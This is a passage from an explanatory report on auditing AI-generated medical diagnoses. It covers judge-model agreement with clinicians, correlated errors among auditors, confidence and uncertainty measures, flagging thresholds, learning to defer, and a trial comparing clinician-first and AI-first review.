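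The poor results have two plausible explanations. An instruction to find fault can push a model away from a correct answer, which would explain the losses on PubMedQA. Also, a model that made an error because it lacked a fact still lacks that fact when it checks its answer. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, warns that models in the same family can share such gaps in knowledge, so a GPT-based judge may give high scores to GPT-written text containing errors that GPT models generally fail to recognise.

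Showing the auditor the original reasoning may also do harm. In Ghafouri's experiment, it brought no overall improvement and lowered the judges' detection score for misreported values by 0.18. Perhaps a wrong potassium level looks more believable after a paragraph that interprets it. If so, it would be better for the auditor to independently assess the patient's data before seeing the draft's argument.

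### A different model as judge

A second model may contain knowledge that the first lacked. Its agreement with clinicians depends heavily on the task. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026), which covers 49 articles, reports agreement of 0.82 to 0.93 on structured tasks. On complex reasoning, agreement drops to about the level found among experts themselves. The review treats this as a limit that a better judge model could not raise, because the experts do not agree on a single right answer.

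*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) cites a study in which five open-source models checked answers to 270 medical questions for eight kinds of safety problem and agreed with human annotators 68% to 99% of the time. High raw agreement can be misleading when problems are rare, because a model that never finds one will still usually agree with the annotators.

AI evaluators agree less with clinicians in harder comparisons. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes one based on real cases, in which the ratings of more than 400 physicians differed substantially from those of AI evaluators. In another, the best of five AI judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria, and pooling the judges' verdicts helped only a little. *AI Consilium* concludes that developers should validate a judge separately for each criterion. A hospital that wants an auditor to look for missing diagnoses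 would therefore need evidence of how well it finds them, not just a good overall score.

A model built for medicine is not necessarily a better auditor. MedGemma, a medical model and one of Ghafouri's six judges, did worse than a general-purpose model and was the only judge to miss potentially dangerous overdoses.

### Removing one piece of evidence

Unlike the checks described so far, which examine the draft's contents, evidence removal tests what the answer depends on. Afolabi and colleagues used it on exam questions.

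Bao and colleagues removed one source of information at a time from the final chart of each Decision2Care case and had the agent make the diagnosis again. Doctors rely on lipase and amylase, enzymes that rise in the blood when the pancreas is inflamed, to diagnose pancreatitis. In the 37 pancreatitis cases that had these results, removing them cut accuracy by 54.1 percentage points, a net loss of 20 correct diagnoses. Removing any other source from the pancreatitis cases did not change accuracy. Across all 12 diseases, removing imaging reduced accuracy the most, by 24.4 points for CT reports and 16.4 points for ultrasound reports, in the cases that had them. Removing the routine blood tests, the physical examination or the vital signs changed accuracy by at most 1.3 points. As with the exam questions, this does not prove that the agent ignored them.

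Bao and colleagues used the same method to investigate Decision2Care's most worrying mistakes. In four of the 546 cases, the agent gave a wrong diagnosis with a confidence of at least 0.70, high enough to escape review. All four concerned the gallbladder, bile ducts or pancreas. In each, confidence rose from 0.23–0.47 to 0.72–0.85 when the agent received a single imaging report. When they removed that report, the agent reached the correct diagnosis in three of the four.

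The fourth patient had pancreatitis caused by gallstones. The ultrasound report called the findings "compatible with acute cholecystitis", and the agent adopted that as its diagnosis without ordering pancreatic enzyme tests. When the researchers added the lipase result from the hospital's records, the diagnosis stayed wrong, but confidence fell to 0.62, low enough to send the case to a clinician. The error was partly due to a missing test, which deleting information could not have revealed.

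One of the other three may not have been a real error. A CT scan the day after a gallbladder operation showed bleeding in the abdomen. The agent diagnosed the bleeding, but the hospital had recorded the cholecystitis that led to the operation.

This is a good method for investigating a known mistake, but in a preliminary audit, no one yet knows which diagnoses are wrong. Many correct diagnoses also rest on one report, as when the chest CT revealed the clot in the patient whose gallbladder had been removed. A clinician can use the test to find which report to reread. For such cases, Bao and colleagues suggest following up with a second opinion on the scan itself from a model that reads images.

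### How well AI finds errors in clinical notes

Most measurements of AI auditing on clinical text use a collection of 3,848 texts called MEDEC. *MedGuards* (2026) describes it as the first benchmark for finding and correcting errors in clinical notes. Each text is either correct or contains one error that annotators planted, such as a wrong diagnosis or the wrong organism for an infection. A model has to decide whether there is an error, identify the sentence that contains it and correct it (*Medmarks*, 2026). Nearly half of the errors are in managing the patient and about a third are in diagnosis, according to *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025).

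In *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes*, Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill (2026) tested several models on the first of these tasks, deciding whether a text contains an error. They compared the results with those of two doctors from the original MEDEC study. Some of the texts come from exam questions and others from real hospital notes.

| Auditor | Exam-style texts | Hospital notes | Combined accuracy |
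|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 | 81.3% | 76.0% | 79.6% |
| Doctor 2 | 68.9% | 77.2% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5, standard prompt | 72.0% | 57.6% | 66.9% |
| GPT-5, optimised prompt | 81.6% | 72.9% | 78.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, standard prompt | 62.5% | 71.9% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, standard prompt | 60.2% | 53.4% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, optimised prompt | 70.0% | 67.1% | 69.0% |

With the better prompt, GPT-5 came close to the stronger doctor and beat the weaker one overall, but it scored below both on the hospital notes. The doctors' scores also show that planted errors can be hard to spot, even for a reader who knows there may be one.

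The prompt made such a difference because the models flagged too much. Under the standard prompt, Qwen3-32B wrongly flagged 76.2% of the correct exam-style texts. Myles and colleagues had a language model study the mistakes and repeatedly rewrite the prompt. The best version for GPT-5 told the auditor to be conservative and to accept reasonable variations in practice. It substantially reduced false alarms but also slightly reduced the share of real errors detected. *A Systematic Analysis* found that adding similar solved examples to the prompt helped models find more of the faulty sentences and make fewer needless corrections.

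The task resembles that of AI Consult, which raises red alerts on clinicians' notes, but it is simpler in that a MEDEC text has at most one error, while a real note can contain several. The optimised prompt includes this limit. These models date from 2025 and have successors, so the scores are a better guide to the kinds of failure than to current performance.

### What the flags cost

Accuracy on a benchmark does not show how much work an auditor creates, because that also depends on how often the drafts are wrong. Suppose an AI writes 1,000 drafts, of which 10% contain a material error, meaning one that could change the patient's care. The auditor catches 80% of the faulty drafts and wrongly flags 15% of the sound ones. (All these figures are invented.)

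| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material error | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Sound | 135 | 765 | 900 |
| Total | 215 | 785 | 1,000 |

Clinicians who open the 215 flagged drafts find a real error in 80 of them, or 37%. The other 785 drafts pass the audit, but 20 of these are wrong. This error rate of about 2.5% is an improvement on the 10% rate among all drafts, but a clinician who reads only the flagged drafts will not see those 20.

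As the AI that writes the drafts improves, a larger share of the same auditor's flags will be false. If only 2% of drafts were faulty, the auditor would flag 16 real errors and 147 sound drafts, so nine flags in ten would be false. With the false-alarm rate of Qwen3-32B under the standard prompt, it would flag 686 of the 900 sound drafts in the table.

### Why a second auditor may add little

A second auditor could catch some of the remaining 20 errors. If it also misses 20% of errors, and its misses are independent of the first auditor's, both would miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 of the errors, or 4 of the 100.

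That calculation fails if the two auditors have blind spots in common. Suppose that b of the 100 errors involve something neither model can recognise, such as a drug interaction that was missing from the training data of both. Each auditor also misses some of the remaining errors, independently of the other, which brings its own total to 20. The number that both miss is then:

b + (20 − b)² / (100 − b)

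This gives the original 4 missed errors when b = 0, about 11 when b = 10, and about 15 when b = 15. In the last case, the second auditor catches only about 5 of the 20 errors that the first one missed. If the two auditors' false alarms are independent, together they flag about 250 of the 900 sound drafts, up from 135 with one auditor. Clinicians would then open about 115 more sound drafts to find about 5 more errors.

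A hospital could easily overlook this, because each auditor still catches 80% of errors when tested alone. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge* lists the "Shared Ignorance Problem" among the main reasons validation of AI judges fails in healthcare, and notes that current methods test judges one at a time.

There is good evidence from outside medicine that models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. The overlap was greater among models from the same company and among more accurate models, even those from different companies. The study also used some models to grade others. A judge overrated models weaker than itself because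 it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too.

The 60% figure cannot be used directly in the formula above, which needs the chance that the second auditor misses an error the first has missed. But other results also suggest that choosing a different supplier is, on its own, a weak safeguard. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. Using a different type of model may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared how language models and Jev, the decision model inside Decision2Care, graded against set criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors, although disagreement among the human raters may account for some of these errors.

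A vote among many models has the same weakness. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4% of questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. The models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. In an audit, unanimous approval by several models is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent.

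Legal questions and general knowledge tests differ from clinical notes, so the overlap in the errors that auditors miss could be quite different in a hospital. It is safer to combine checks that fail for different reasons. A dose rule does not share a language model's gaps in knowledge if it takes its values directly from the laboratory system, but it is less independent if a language model supplies them. A hospital can also measure the overlap directly by planting known errors in a set of drafts, running every auditor on those drafts and counting the errors that all the auditors miss.

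## Choosing which uncertainties to flag

An audit can raise more objections than a clinician has time to read, so the system needs a rule for which ones to flag. The rule depends on what a flag is meant to convey. For the 58-year-old woman with a cough, a flag on the leading diagnosis, pneumonia, could mean any of three things.

| Meaning of the flag | In this case | What would help |
|---|---|---|
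| The model is unsure | Given the same file several times, the AI sometimes answers pneumonia and sometimes a clot | A second opinion on the same facts |
| The evidence cannot settle the question | A cough and pain on breathing in fit both conditions | Another question or a test |
| An error would be costly | Pneumonia is probably right, but an untreated clot can kill | A check, even though the AI is probably right |

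*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a patient who mentions only stomach pain and a fever, and a model that diagnoses food poisoning. Appendicitis or a urinary infection would fit the same facts, so high confidence would be premature even if the diagnosis turned out to be correct. The flag should give its reason, because a clinician can't tell from a bare figure such as "confidence 60%" whether to rethink the case or order a test.

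### Stated confidence and option probabilities

The simplest way to measure a model's uncertainty is to ask for a confidence rating from 0 to 100 along with the answer. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) tested this with nine language models on 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam. Each model's typical rating was between 90 and 100, and wrong answers got high ratings too.

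Confidence measures are often scored by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. The stated confidence ratings scored between 0.51 and 0.70.

The same study also recorded the probability that each model assigned to the letter of its chosen option. This did better with every model, with AUROCs from 0.70 to 0.87. When there are K lettered options and the model gives letter k a log probability of ℓₖ, software can rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1:

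pₖ = exp(ℓₖ) / [exp(ℓ₁) + … + exp(ℓ_K)]

Bao and colleagues used this formula when they ran Decision2Care with an ordinary language model in place of Jev.

The resulting numbers are hard to interpret as percentages. For GPT-4o, the best of the nine models, the cut-off that best separated right from wrong answers rounds to 100%. GPT-4o was right on 98% of answers above the cut-off and 66% of those below it, but 13% of its wrong answers were above the cut-off. All nine models date from 2024 or earlier, so the comparison between the two measures is more useful now than the scores themselves.

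A diagnosis in free text has no single option letter, so software has to combine the probabilities of its tokens. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* gives one common formula, which the 2025 paper applies to an answer of m tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₘ:

confidence = exp[(ln p₁ + … + ln pₘ) / m]

Long medical terms distort averages of this kind. In an example from Ren and colleagues, a model wrongly diagnosed "anticholinergic toxicity", a term it wrote in five pieces. Its uncertainty was very high for the first piece, "Ant", but the others followed almost automatically, and the average came to 0.754. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) warn in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* that next-word probability is not pre-test probability, a doctor's estimate of how likely a disease is before a test.

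According to *Just how sure are you?* (2026), token probabilities become less reliable after developers train a model on human preferences, as they do with most chatbots. Some suppliers also withhold these probabilities, so Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out Claude and Gemini.

### Agreement and entropy over meanings

Another approach is to run the same case n times and use the fraction of runs that give the most common answer as the confidence. This works with any model, but it requires n runs and measures only how stable the answer is. Ren and colleagues give the example of a patient whose only symptom is fever. Flu, a cold and pneumonia are all possible, but a model trained on far more text about flu may answer "flu" every time. Using several different models does not fully solve this, because they share many of their errors. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*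 also found shared errors on its hardest questions.

Agreement between runs is also useless if the model's answers hardly vary. Decision2Care gave the same diagnosis in all five runs for 451 of its 546 cases, and agreement had an AUROC of 0.51, which is close to chance.

Counting identical answers has a further problem, because "pulmonary embolism" and "a clot in the lung" look like a disagreement. Semantic entropy measures the spread of meanings instead. *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy* describes the procedure for questions about medical images. The researchers generated 15 answers to each question with a setting that makes the output more random. The same model then compared the answers in pairs, and two answers went into one group only if each implied the other. If group k holds a share pₖ of the answers, the entropy is:

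H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p_K ln p_K)

Suppose 5 of 15 answers are "pulmonary embolism", 5 are "a clot in the lung" and 5 are "pneumonia". Treated as three different answers, they have an entropy of 1.10. Grouping the first two, which mean the same thing, lowers the entropy to 0.64. It would be 0 if all 15 meant the same thing. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) describes a version of this measure that weights each answer by the probability the model gave it and converts an entropy of 0 into a confidence of 1.

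Ren and colleagues compared 27 measures, including all of those above, on 583 cases revealed in six stages, from 1% of the information to 100%. They tested Llama 3.1 and GPT-4.1 and checked whether confidence rose with accuracy. No measure was reliable in every setting. With Llama 3.1, the correlation for semantic entropy was 0.90 on exam cases, but 0.72 and 0.51 on two sets of doctor–patient conversations, and neither of the lower correlations was statistically significant.

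Stated confidence did best overall, with correlations of at least 0.98 on all three sets when the model was GPT-4.1. This seems to contradict Bentegeac and colleagues, but the correlations appear to rest on only six points, one for each stage, so any measure that rises as facts accumulate would score well. When Ren and colleagues tested how well each measure separated right from wrong diagnoses, stated confidence did poorly on the exam cases. It may therefore track how complete the evidence is without reliably showing whether a particular answer is wrong.

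### Measuring gaps in the evidence

Ren and colleagues also built MedConf, which directly addresses the second meaning of a flag. The model proposes a diagnosis, retrieves medical texts about it and lists the expected symptoms with their importance. It then labels each symptom as supported by the patient's account, contradicted by it or missing from it, and scores the diagnosis from 0 to 100. For a patient with stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, the model proposed appendicitis, and MedConf scored it 30 because other decisive symptoms were missing from the account. On one of the three sets, with Llama 3.1, MedConf's AUROC was 0.129 higher than the average AUROC of the 27 other measures.

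The labels closely resemble the lists that QMR produced decades earlier for a physician's own diagnosis. They may be more useful than the score, since the clinician can ask about each missing symptom. However, MedConf examines only the proposed diagnosis, so it could score pneumonia highly in a patient whose findings fit a clot equally well.

A system can also give the model a way to decline to answer. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) found that even very accurate models often failed to abstain when uncertain about medical multiple-choice questions. An explicit option to abstain helped consistently, while larger models and more elaborate prompts made little difference.

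### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of answers. The designer chooses an acceptable miss rate α, and the method promises that the set contains the true answer with a probability of at least 1 − α:

P(true diagnosis is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

To build the sets, software takes n past cases with known diagnoses and scores the model's error on each one, such as 1 minus the probability it gave to the true diagnosis. It sorts these scores from lowest to highest and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 cases and α = 0.1, that is the 90th score. If that score is 0.85, every future set includes all diagnoses to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.15.

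For the woman with a cough, the invented probabilities were 0.70 for pneumonia, 0.20 for a clot and 0.10 for anything else. Her set would contain both pneumonia and the clot, and the system could flag her case because the set has more than one diagnosis. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a set with several labels indicates uncertainty, while an empty set means the case is too unusual for any of the labels.

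The method's guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, as long as new patients resemble past ones. It holds on average, not for each patient or each disease.

### Calibration

The decision to flag a case should depend on how likely the answer is to be wrong. A measure can rank cases well without supplying that probability. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy: answers given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Researchers often measure it by sorting N answers into groups by confidence and averaging the gaps, where group b has n_b answers:

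calibration error = sum over groups of (n_b / N) × |accuracy − mean confidence|

Ye and colleagues caution that the result depends on where the groups begin and end, and can rank models in the wrong order. The Brier score, which doesn't use groups, is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better.

A model's stated confidence can have a good Brier score and still not be useful for flagging. GPT-4o answered 89% of the exam questions correctly, and its stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.10. A program that assigned 89% confidence to every answer would have scored 0.098, but it could not have shown which answers were doubtful. Developers therefore need to report discrimination, as measured by the AUROC, as well as calibration.

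### When a flag is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that the AI's answer is wrong, L the cost of an error that nobody catches, r the cost of a review, and c the share of errors that a review catches. If the system does not flag the case, the expected cost is pL. If it does, the hospital pays for the review and for the errors that slip through, which comes to r + (1 − c)pL. Flagging is cheaper when

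r + (1 − c)pL < pL, which simplifies to p > r / (cL).

Suppose we weight an uncaught error 20 times as heavily as a review. If the clinician catches every error (c = 1), the system should flag any answer with more than a 5% (1/20) chance of being wrong. If she catches half of them (c = 0.5), the threshold rises to 10%.

When review catches fewer errors, fewer cases are worth flagging, because a flag is worth only the errors that the review catches. Suppose a review costs 1, an uncaught error costs 20, and an answer has an 8% chance of error. The expected cost is 1.6 without review and 1 with a perfect review. With a review that catches half the errors, it is 1.8, because the hospital pays for the review and keeps half the risk.

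The third meaning of a flag applies here because missing some diagnoses does more harm than missing others. If missing a clot counts as 200 units of harm, the threshold with perfect review is 0.5%, so the system should flag a clot above that probability even when the AI is almost sure of pneumonia. The designer can calculate a separate threshold for each dangerous alternative diagnosis without changing the AI's confidence in the leading one.

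The formula assumes that review never does harm. If the clinician also turns a share h of correct answers into wrong ones, the threshold becomes (r + hL) / [(c + h)L]. With c = 0.5 and h = 0.02, it rises from 10% to about 13.5%. The hospital can estimate c and h by measuring what its clinicians do with flagged cases. The ratio of L to r is partly a value judgement, and if no one chooses it openly, a software default will determine it.

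### Chow's rule and learning to defer

When c = 1, the formula is equivalent to a rule that C. K. Chow derived for machines that read printed characters, best known from a 1970 paper. The machine chooses the most probable character unless that character's probability is below 1 − t, where t is the penalty for rejecting a character divided by the penalty for an error. If t = 1/20, the machine rejects a character when its best guess has a probability below 95%. Chow's rule treats the penalty for a rejection as fixed, however hard the case is for the person who receives it.

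Learning to defer drops that assumption. Deferral means handing a case to a clinician because the system is not confident enough in its own answer, and these methods also estimate how likely the clinician is to be wrong. If that probability is q, flagging costs r + qL and not flagging costs pL, so the system should flag when

p − q > r / L.

With r/L at 5%, a case is worth flagging if the AI has an 8% chance of error and the clinician has a 1% chance, but not if the chances are 30% and 27%, even though the AI is much less certain in the second case. The second patient still has a high risk of a wrong diagnosis, and more evidence would probably help more than having either the AI or the clinician decide. This is a reason to keep flags about missing evidence separate from deferral.

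*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) traces the idea of a model deferring some cases to a human to Madras and colleagues, who proposed it in 2018 to improve the accuracy and fairness of humans and AI working together. In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag formalised it as training two models together, one that makes the prediction and a "rejector" that assigns each case to the AI or a human.

Most tests of these methods have used simulated clinicians. In *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) instead used readings that real radiologists made of 324 chest X-rays, with and without AI assistance. They kept the AI model fixed and trained only the rejector. The radiologists had not all read the same images, so Sun and colleagues pooled their answers into a single average reader.

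| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 91.9% |
| AI alone | 92.0% |
| Radiologist with AI assistance | 92.3% |
| Classic learning to defer | 92.0% |
| Learning to defer, with the option of AI assistance | 97.5% |

The classic method, which chooses between the AI and an unassisted radiologist, was no better than the AI alone. Sun and colleagues added a third choice, a radiologist who sees the AI's output. Their best system deferred 38.2% of cases and was far more accurate than any single reader.

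However, a version of the rejector that received only the name of the finding, such as an enlarged heart, and no information about the image did just as well. This version treats every image the same way for a given finding, so it can learn that assisted radiologists are better at one finding and the AI at another, but it cannot pick out a difficult case. A hospital could write the same policy as a short table. The new method also beat the classic one on two larger datasets, but in those tests the researchers simulated the AI's answers and the effect of its assistance.

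### Decision2Care's deferral results

Bao and colleagues tested a simpler form of deferral, based only on the AI's confidence. After each work-up, they used one more yes/no question to ask the decision model whether the proposed diagnosis was the patient's main diagnosis, given the chart. The system retained cases where the probability was at least 0.70, keeping its diagnosis without review, and flagged the rest for a clinician.

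| | Correct diagnosis | Wrong diagnosis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retained | 265 | 4 | 269 |
| Flagged | 210 | 67 | 277 |
| Total | 475 | 71 | 546 |

The flags covered 94% of the errors, and a clinician would have opened about four flagged cases for each error. The retained diagnoses were 98.5% correct (95% confidence interval 96.2% to 99.4%). This was a simulation on past records, so no clinician reviewed the flagged cases.

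Decision2Care's confidence had an AUROC of 0.831. For the text-writing agent MIRA-v2, Bao and colleagues used agreement over five runs as the measure of confidence, and its AUROC was 0.827 with GLM-5, 0.830 with GPT-OSS-120B and 0.870 with Claude Sonnet 5. None of the differences was statistically clear. When each MIRA-v2 version also retained its 269 most confident cases, it kept 5 errors with GLM-5, 9 with GPT-OSS-120B and 3 with Claude Sonnet 5. Decision2Care's main advantage was cost. It needed only one cheap run, while five runs of MIRA-v2 cost between $103 and $399.

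Bao and colleagues chose 0.70 because it retained about half of these same cases, not because of any estimate of costs. Their results at other cut-offs can be used to check the choice against the formula.

| Cases in order of confidence | Number | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence of 0.80 or more | 148 | 1 | 0.7% |
| From 0.70 to 0.80 | 121 | 3 | 2.5% |
| The next 113 cases | 113 | 15 | 13.3% |
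| The least confident 164 cases | 164 | 52 | 31.7% |

With a threshold of 5% or 10%, a hospital would retain the first two groups and flag the other two, as Decision2Care did. If an uncaught error were 100 times as bad as having to do a review, and reviewers never made mistakes, the threshold would be 1% and the hospital would need to flag the second group too.

The table also shows that the confidence score can't be read as a probability of being correct. Accuracy was 97.5% for cases with confidence between 0.70 and 0.80. Over all cases, mean confidence was 0.65 while accuracy was 86.5%, so the score was much too low. Bao and colleagues say that a hospital would need to check the score's calibration locally.

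The overall figures depend heavily on appendicitis, which supplied 130 of the 269 retained cases, all diagnosed correctly. Among cases of other diseases, the system retained 35%, and 2.9% of those diagnoses were wrong. For cholecystitis, it retained 59 cases and got 3 wrong (5.1%).

### Misleading evidence and confident errors

Bao and colleagues then repeated the work-ups under two harder conditions. In one they withheld the patient's history, and in the other they replaced the results that would confirm the disease with normal findings.

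| Record | Accuracy over all cases | Mean confidence | Share retained | Accuracy of retained cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 86.5% | 0.65 | 49.7% | 98.4% |
| History withheld | 59.4% | 0.54 | 35.1% | 97.5% |
| Decisive results made normal | 22.2% | 0.38 | 4.2% | 84.3% |

The first row gives the average over five runs, so it differs slightly from the single run described above. The system responded sensibly to both changes. With false normal results, it flagged nearly everything, which is much safer than still retaining half the cases.

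But the few cases it did retain were wrong about ten times as often as before at the same threshold (15.7% compared with 1.6%). The AUROC fell to 0.569, so confidence hardly separated right answers from wrong ones. The confidence score had been too low on average with complete records and was now too high, so a hospital that had calibrated it on complete records would have been misled. The test was fairly mild in one respect, because a normal scan gives the AI no wrong disease to settle on, unlike the imaging reports behind its four confident errors on complete records.

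No practical confidence threshold removes such errors. To catch the four errors it retained, Decision2Care would have had to flag 200 more cases and keep only its 69 most confident ones. Checks that do not depend on the AI's confidence, such as requiring an enzyme test before ruling out pancreatitis, could catch some of these errors with less review.

### New patient populations

A threshold that works in one hospital may fail in another, where diseases are more or less common and doctors write their notes differently. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) gives an example from models that predict the risk of chronic kidney disease. The conformal sets were supposed to contain the right answer for 90% of patients, but they did so for only 22% to 25% of patients from a different source.

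Nothing in the output would have warned a clinician. Two of the models gave a single answer for nearly every new patient, which normally indicates confidence, but about three quarters of those answers were wrong. These were ordinary risk models, but the guarantee fails for language models for the same reason. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a partial remedy, giving more weight to past cases that resemble the new one. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions covering many subjects, this method gave better coverage than standard conformal prediction.

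A fall in coverage is a clear warning sign, but a hospital can detect it only once it knows the true diagnoses. Clinicians already investigate flagged cases. Errors in unflagged cases may never be discovered, so the hospital also needs to check a random sample of them. If a sample of 300 contains no errors, the true error rate among unflagged cases is probably below 1%.

### Unequal flagging across patient groups

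A single confidence threshold can protect some patients better than others. Suppose the AI is wrong for 100 of 1,000 patients in each of two groups. Its confidence falls below the threshold for 90 of those errors in the first group but only 60 in the second, so the system fails to flag 10 errors in the first group and 40 in the second. It could still flag the same number of patients in both, so a hospital that compared only the flagging rates would not notice the difference.

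Conformal sets can hide the same problem. If 80% of patients belong to a group with 95% coverage and 20% to a group with 70% coverage, overall coverage is 90%.

Confidence measures may work less well outside the setting where developers usually test them. When Bentegeac and colleagues used Chinese-language questions from mainland China's licensing exam, the AUROC of option probabilities fell from 0.71 to 0.56 for one small model and from 0.73 to 0.59 for another. The two exams differ in content as well as language, and neither involves real patients. Still, the result suggests that flags could be less reliable for patients whose notes are in a language the model handles poorly.

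A threshold that sends some diseases to review more often than others can also send some groups of patients more often. Decision2Care retained 88% of appendicitis cases, one of 21 pneumonia cases and none of 13 heart failure cases. Appendicitis is most common in younger people and heart failure in older ones, so the same threshold would probably send many more older patients to review. Older patients could then wait longer, but they could also get a clinician's attention that younger patients do not.

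Learning to defer could reduce or worsen such gaps. If the AI is less accurate for one group and clinicians are not, the method sends more of that group to clinicians. But if clinicians have also been less accurate for that group, p − q is small and it sends fewer. Groups that doctors have historically misdiagnosed more often would then also get less review, which would be efficient under the cost formula.

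A hospital can measure the error rate among retained cases separately for each group and adjust the thresholds. This takes a lot of data, because even if 20 retained cases contain no errors, the true error rate could still be almost 14%. Several hospitals may need to pool their data to tell whether the flags work for small groups.

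## What the clinician sees, and in what order

The value of a clinician's review of a flagged case depends partly on when she forms her own opinion. If she reads the AI's answer first, she may anchor on it. Committing to her own answer first makes the review take longer, and the AI may read her answer before producing its own. The display also matters, because a single recommendation encourages her to accept or reject it, while a comparison of several diagnoses gives her information she can use to reach her own conclusion.

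### A trial of both orders

Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared the two orders in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026). They recruited 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine and just over half still in specialist training. Each physician spent an hour online working on up to six written cases based on real patients. The AI was a version of GPT-4 with long custom instructions but no extra training.

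For each case, the physician named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. The sequence differed between the groups:

- **AI first (27 physicians).** The physician pasted the case into the system, which returned five ranked diagnoses and seven next steps. She then wrote her own answers and could also open a comparison of the two.
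- **Clinician first (43 physicians).** The physician answered with the help of ordinary resources such as Google and medical reference sites. She then pasted in the case together with her answers. The system gave its own analysis, followed by the comparison, and she kept or revised what she had written.

The comparison table listed the candidate diagnoses, showed whether each came from the clinician, the AI or both, and gave a short critique of the evidence. It drew attention to the points of disagreement, much as flags would.

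Other physicians scored each case out of 19 points without knowing where the answers came from. Only 4 points were for the final diagnosis and the next steps. The other 15 were for plausible alternatives and sound use of evidence, so a score of 85% does not mean 85% of the diagnoses were right.

| Who answered | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary resources | 75% |
| Clinician first, then AI | 82% |
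| AI first, then clinician | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The figure for the AI alone comes from the article's results section and is based on 30 answers. The abstract gives 90%, probably because it uses the median, which is 89.5% in the discussion. The difference between the AI alone and the physicians who used it was not statistically clear.

Clinicians did better with either order than with ordinary resources, but the trial had no separate control group. The 75% is the clinician-first group's score on their first answers, so their rise to 82% includes whatever they would have gained from looking at the case again. Everett and colleagues credit their design with the gains, since an ordinary chatbot had not significantly helped physicians with the same cases in a 2024 trial. However, only 8% of the new participants had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

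The overall difference between the two orders was 3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), which could easily be chance in a trial designed to detect a difference of 10. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). It also took slightly less time per case, 631 seconds compared with 688, but the difference in time was statistically significant only after the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions.

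These results favour showing the AI's answer first, but they depend on how good the AI was. It scored 87% alone and the unaided physicians scored 75%, so a physician who moved towards its answer usually moved in the right direction. Moving towards its answer would do harm when the AI was wrong, and the trial did not plant errors to measure that harm. Everett and colleagues suspect that the AI's opinion is more persuasive when it comes before the physician finishes her own assessment, as an earlier study in radiology found.

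The clinician-first order has the advantage of recording what the physician thought before she saw the AI's answer, so Everett and colleagues could count the changes. After physicians consulted the AI, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases (36%) and fell in 12 (8%). Eleven of those 12 scores fell by one point out of four, and the other fell by two. The number of perfect scores rose from 61 to 88.

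The same count cannot be made for the AI-first group because nobody knows what those physicians would have answered alone, so the 8% is not evidence that the clinician-first order does more harm. A hospital that wants to know how often its AI leads clinicians to abandon a correct answer needs to record their answers before they see the AI's, at least for a sample of cases.

The system also failed in simpler ways. In 10% of clinician-first cases it left out the comparison table. It told one physician that a patient with a temperature of 99.6°F (37.6°C) had a fever, and withdrew the claim when she objected.

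### When the AI anchors on the clinician

The designers instructed the AI to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers. But in the clinician-first group it received the case and the answers in the same message, so the answers could still influence its analysis.

The researcher who ran the sessions noticed signs in the transcripts that physicians' answers were influencing the AI's supposedly independent analysis. The team then examined 58 cases, 29 from each group, to see how often the diagnoses written by clinician-first physicians appeared in that analysis. When the AI had read a physician's answers, its analysis included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time. When another physician had given it the same case without any answers, it included all three 3% of the time. For next steps, complete overlap was 52% with the answers and 24% without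 them.

The sample came from only two of the six cases, the team chose the analysis after seeing the transcripts, and another language model did the matching. Even so, 14 of 29 compared with 1 of 29 is a large difference.

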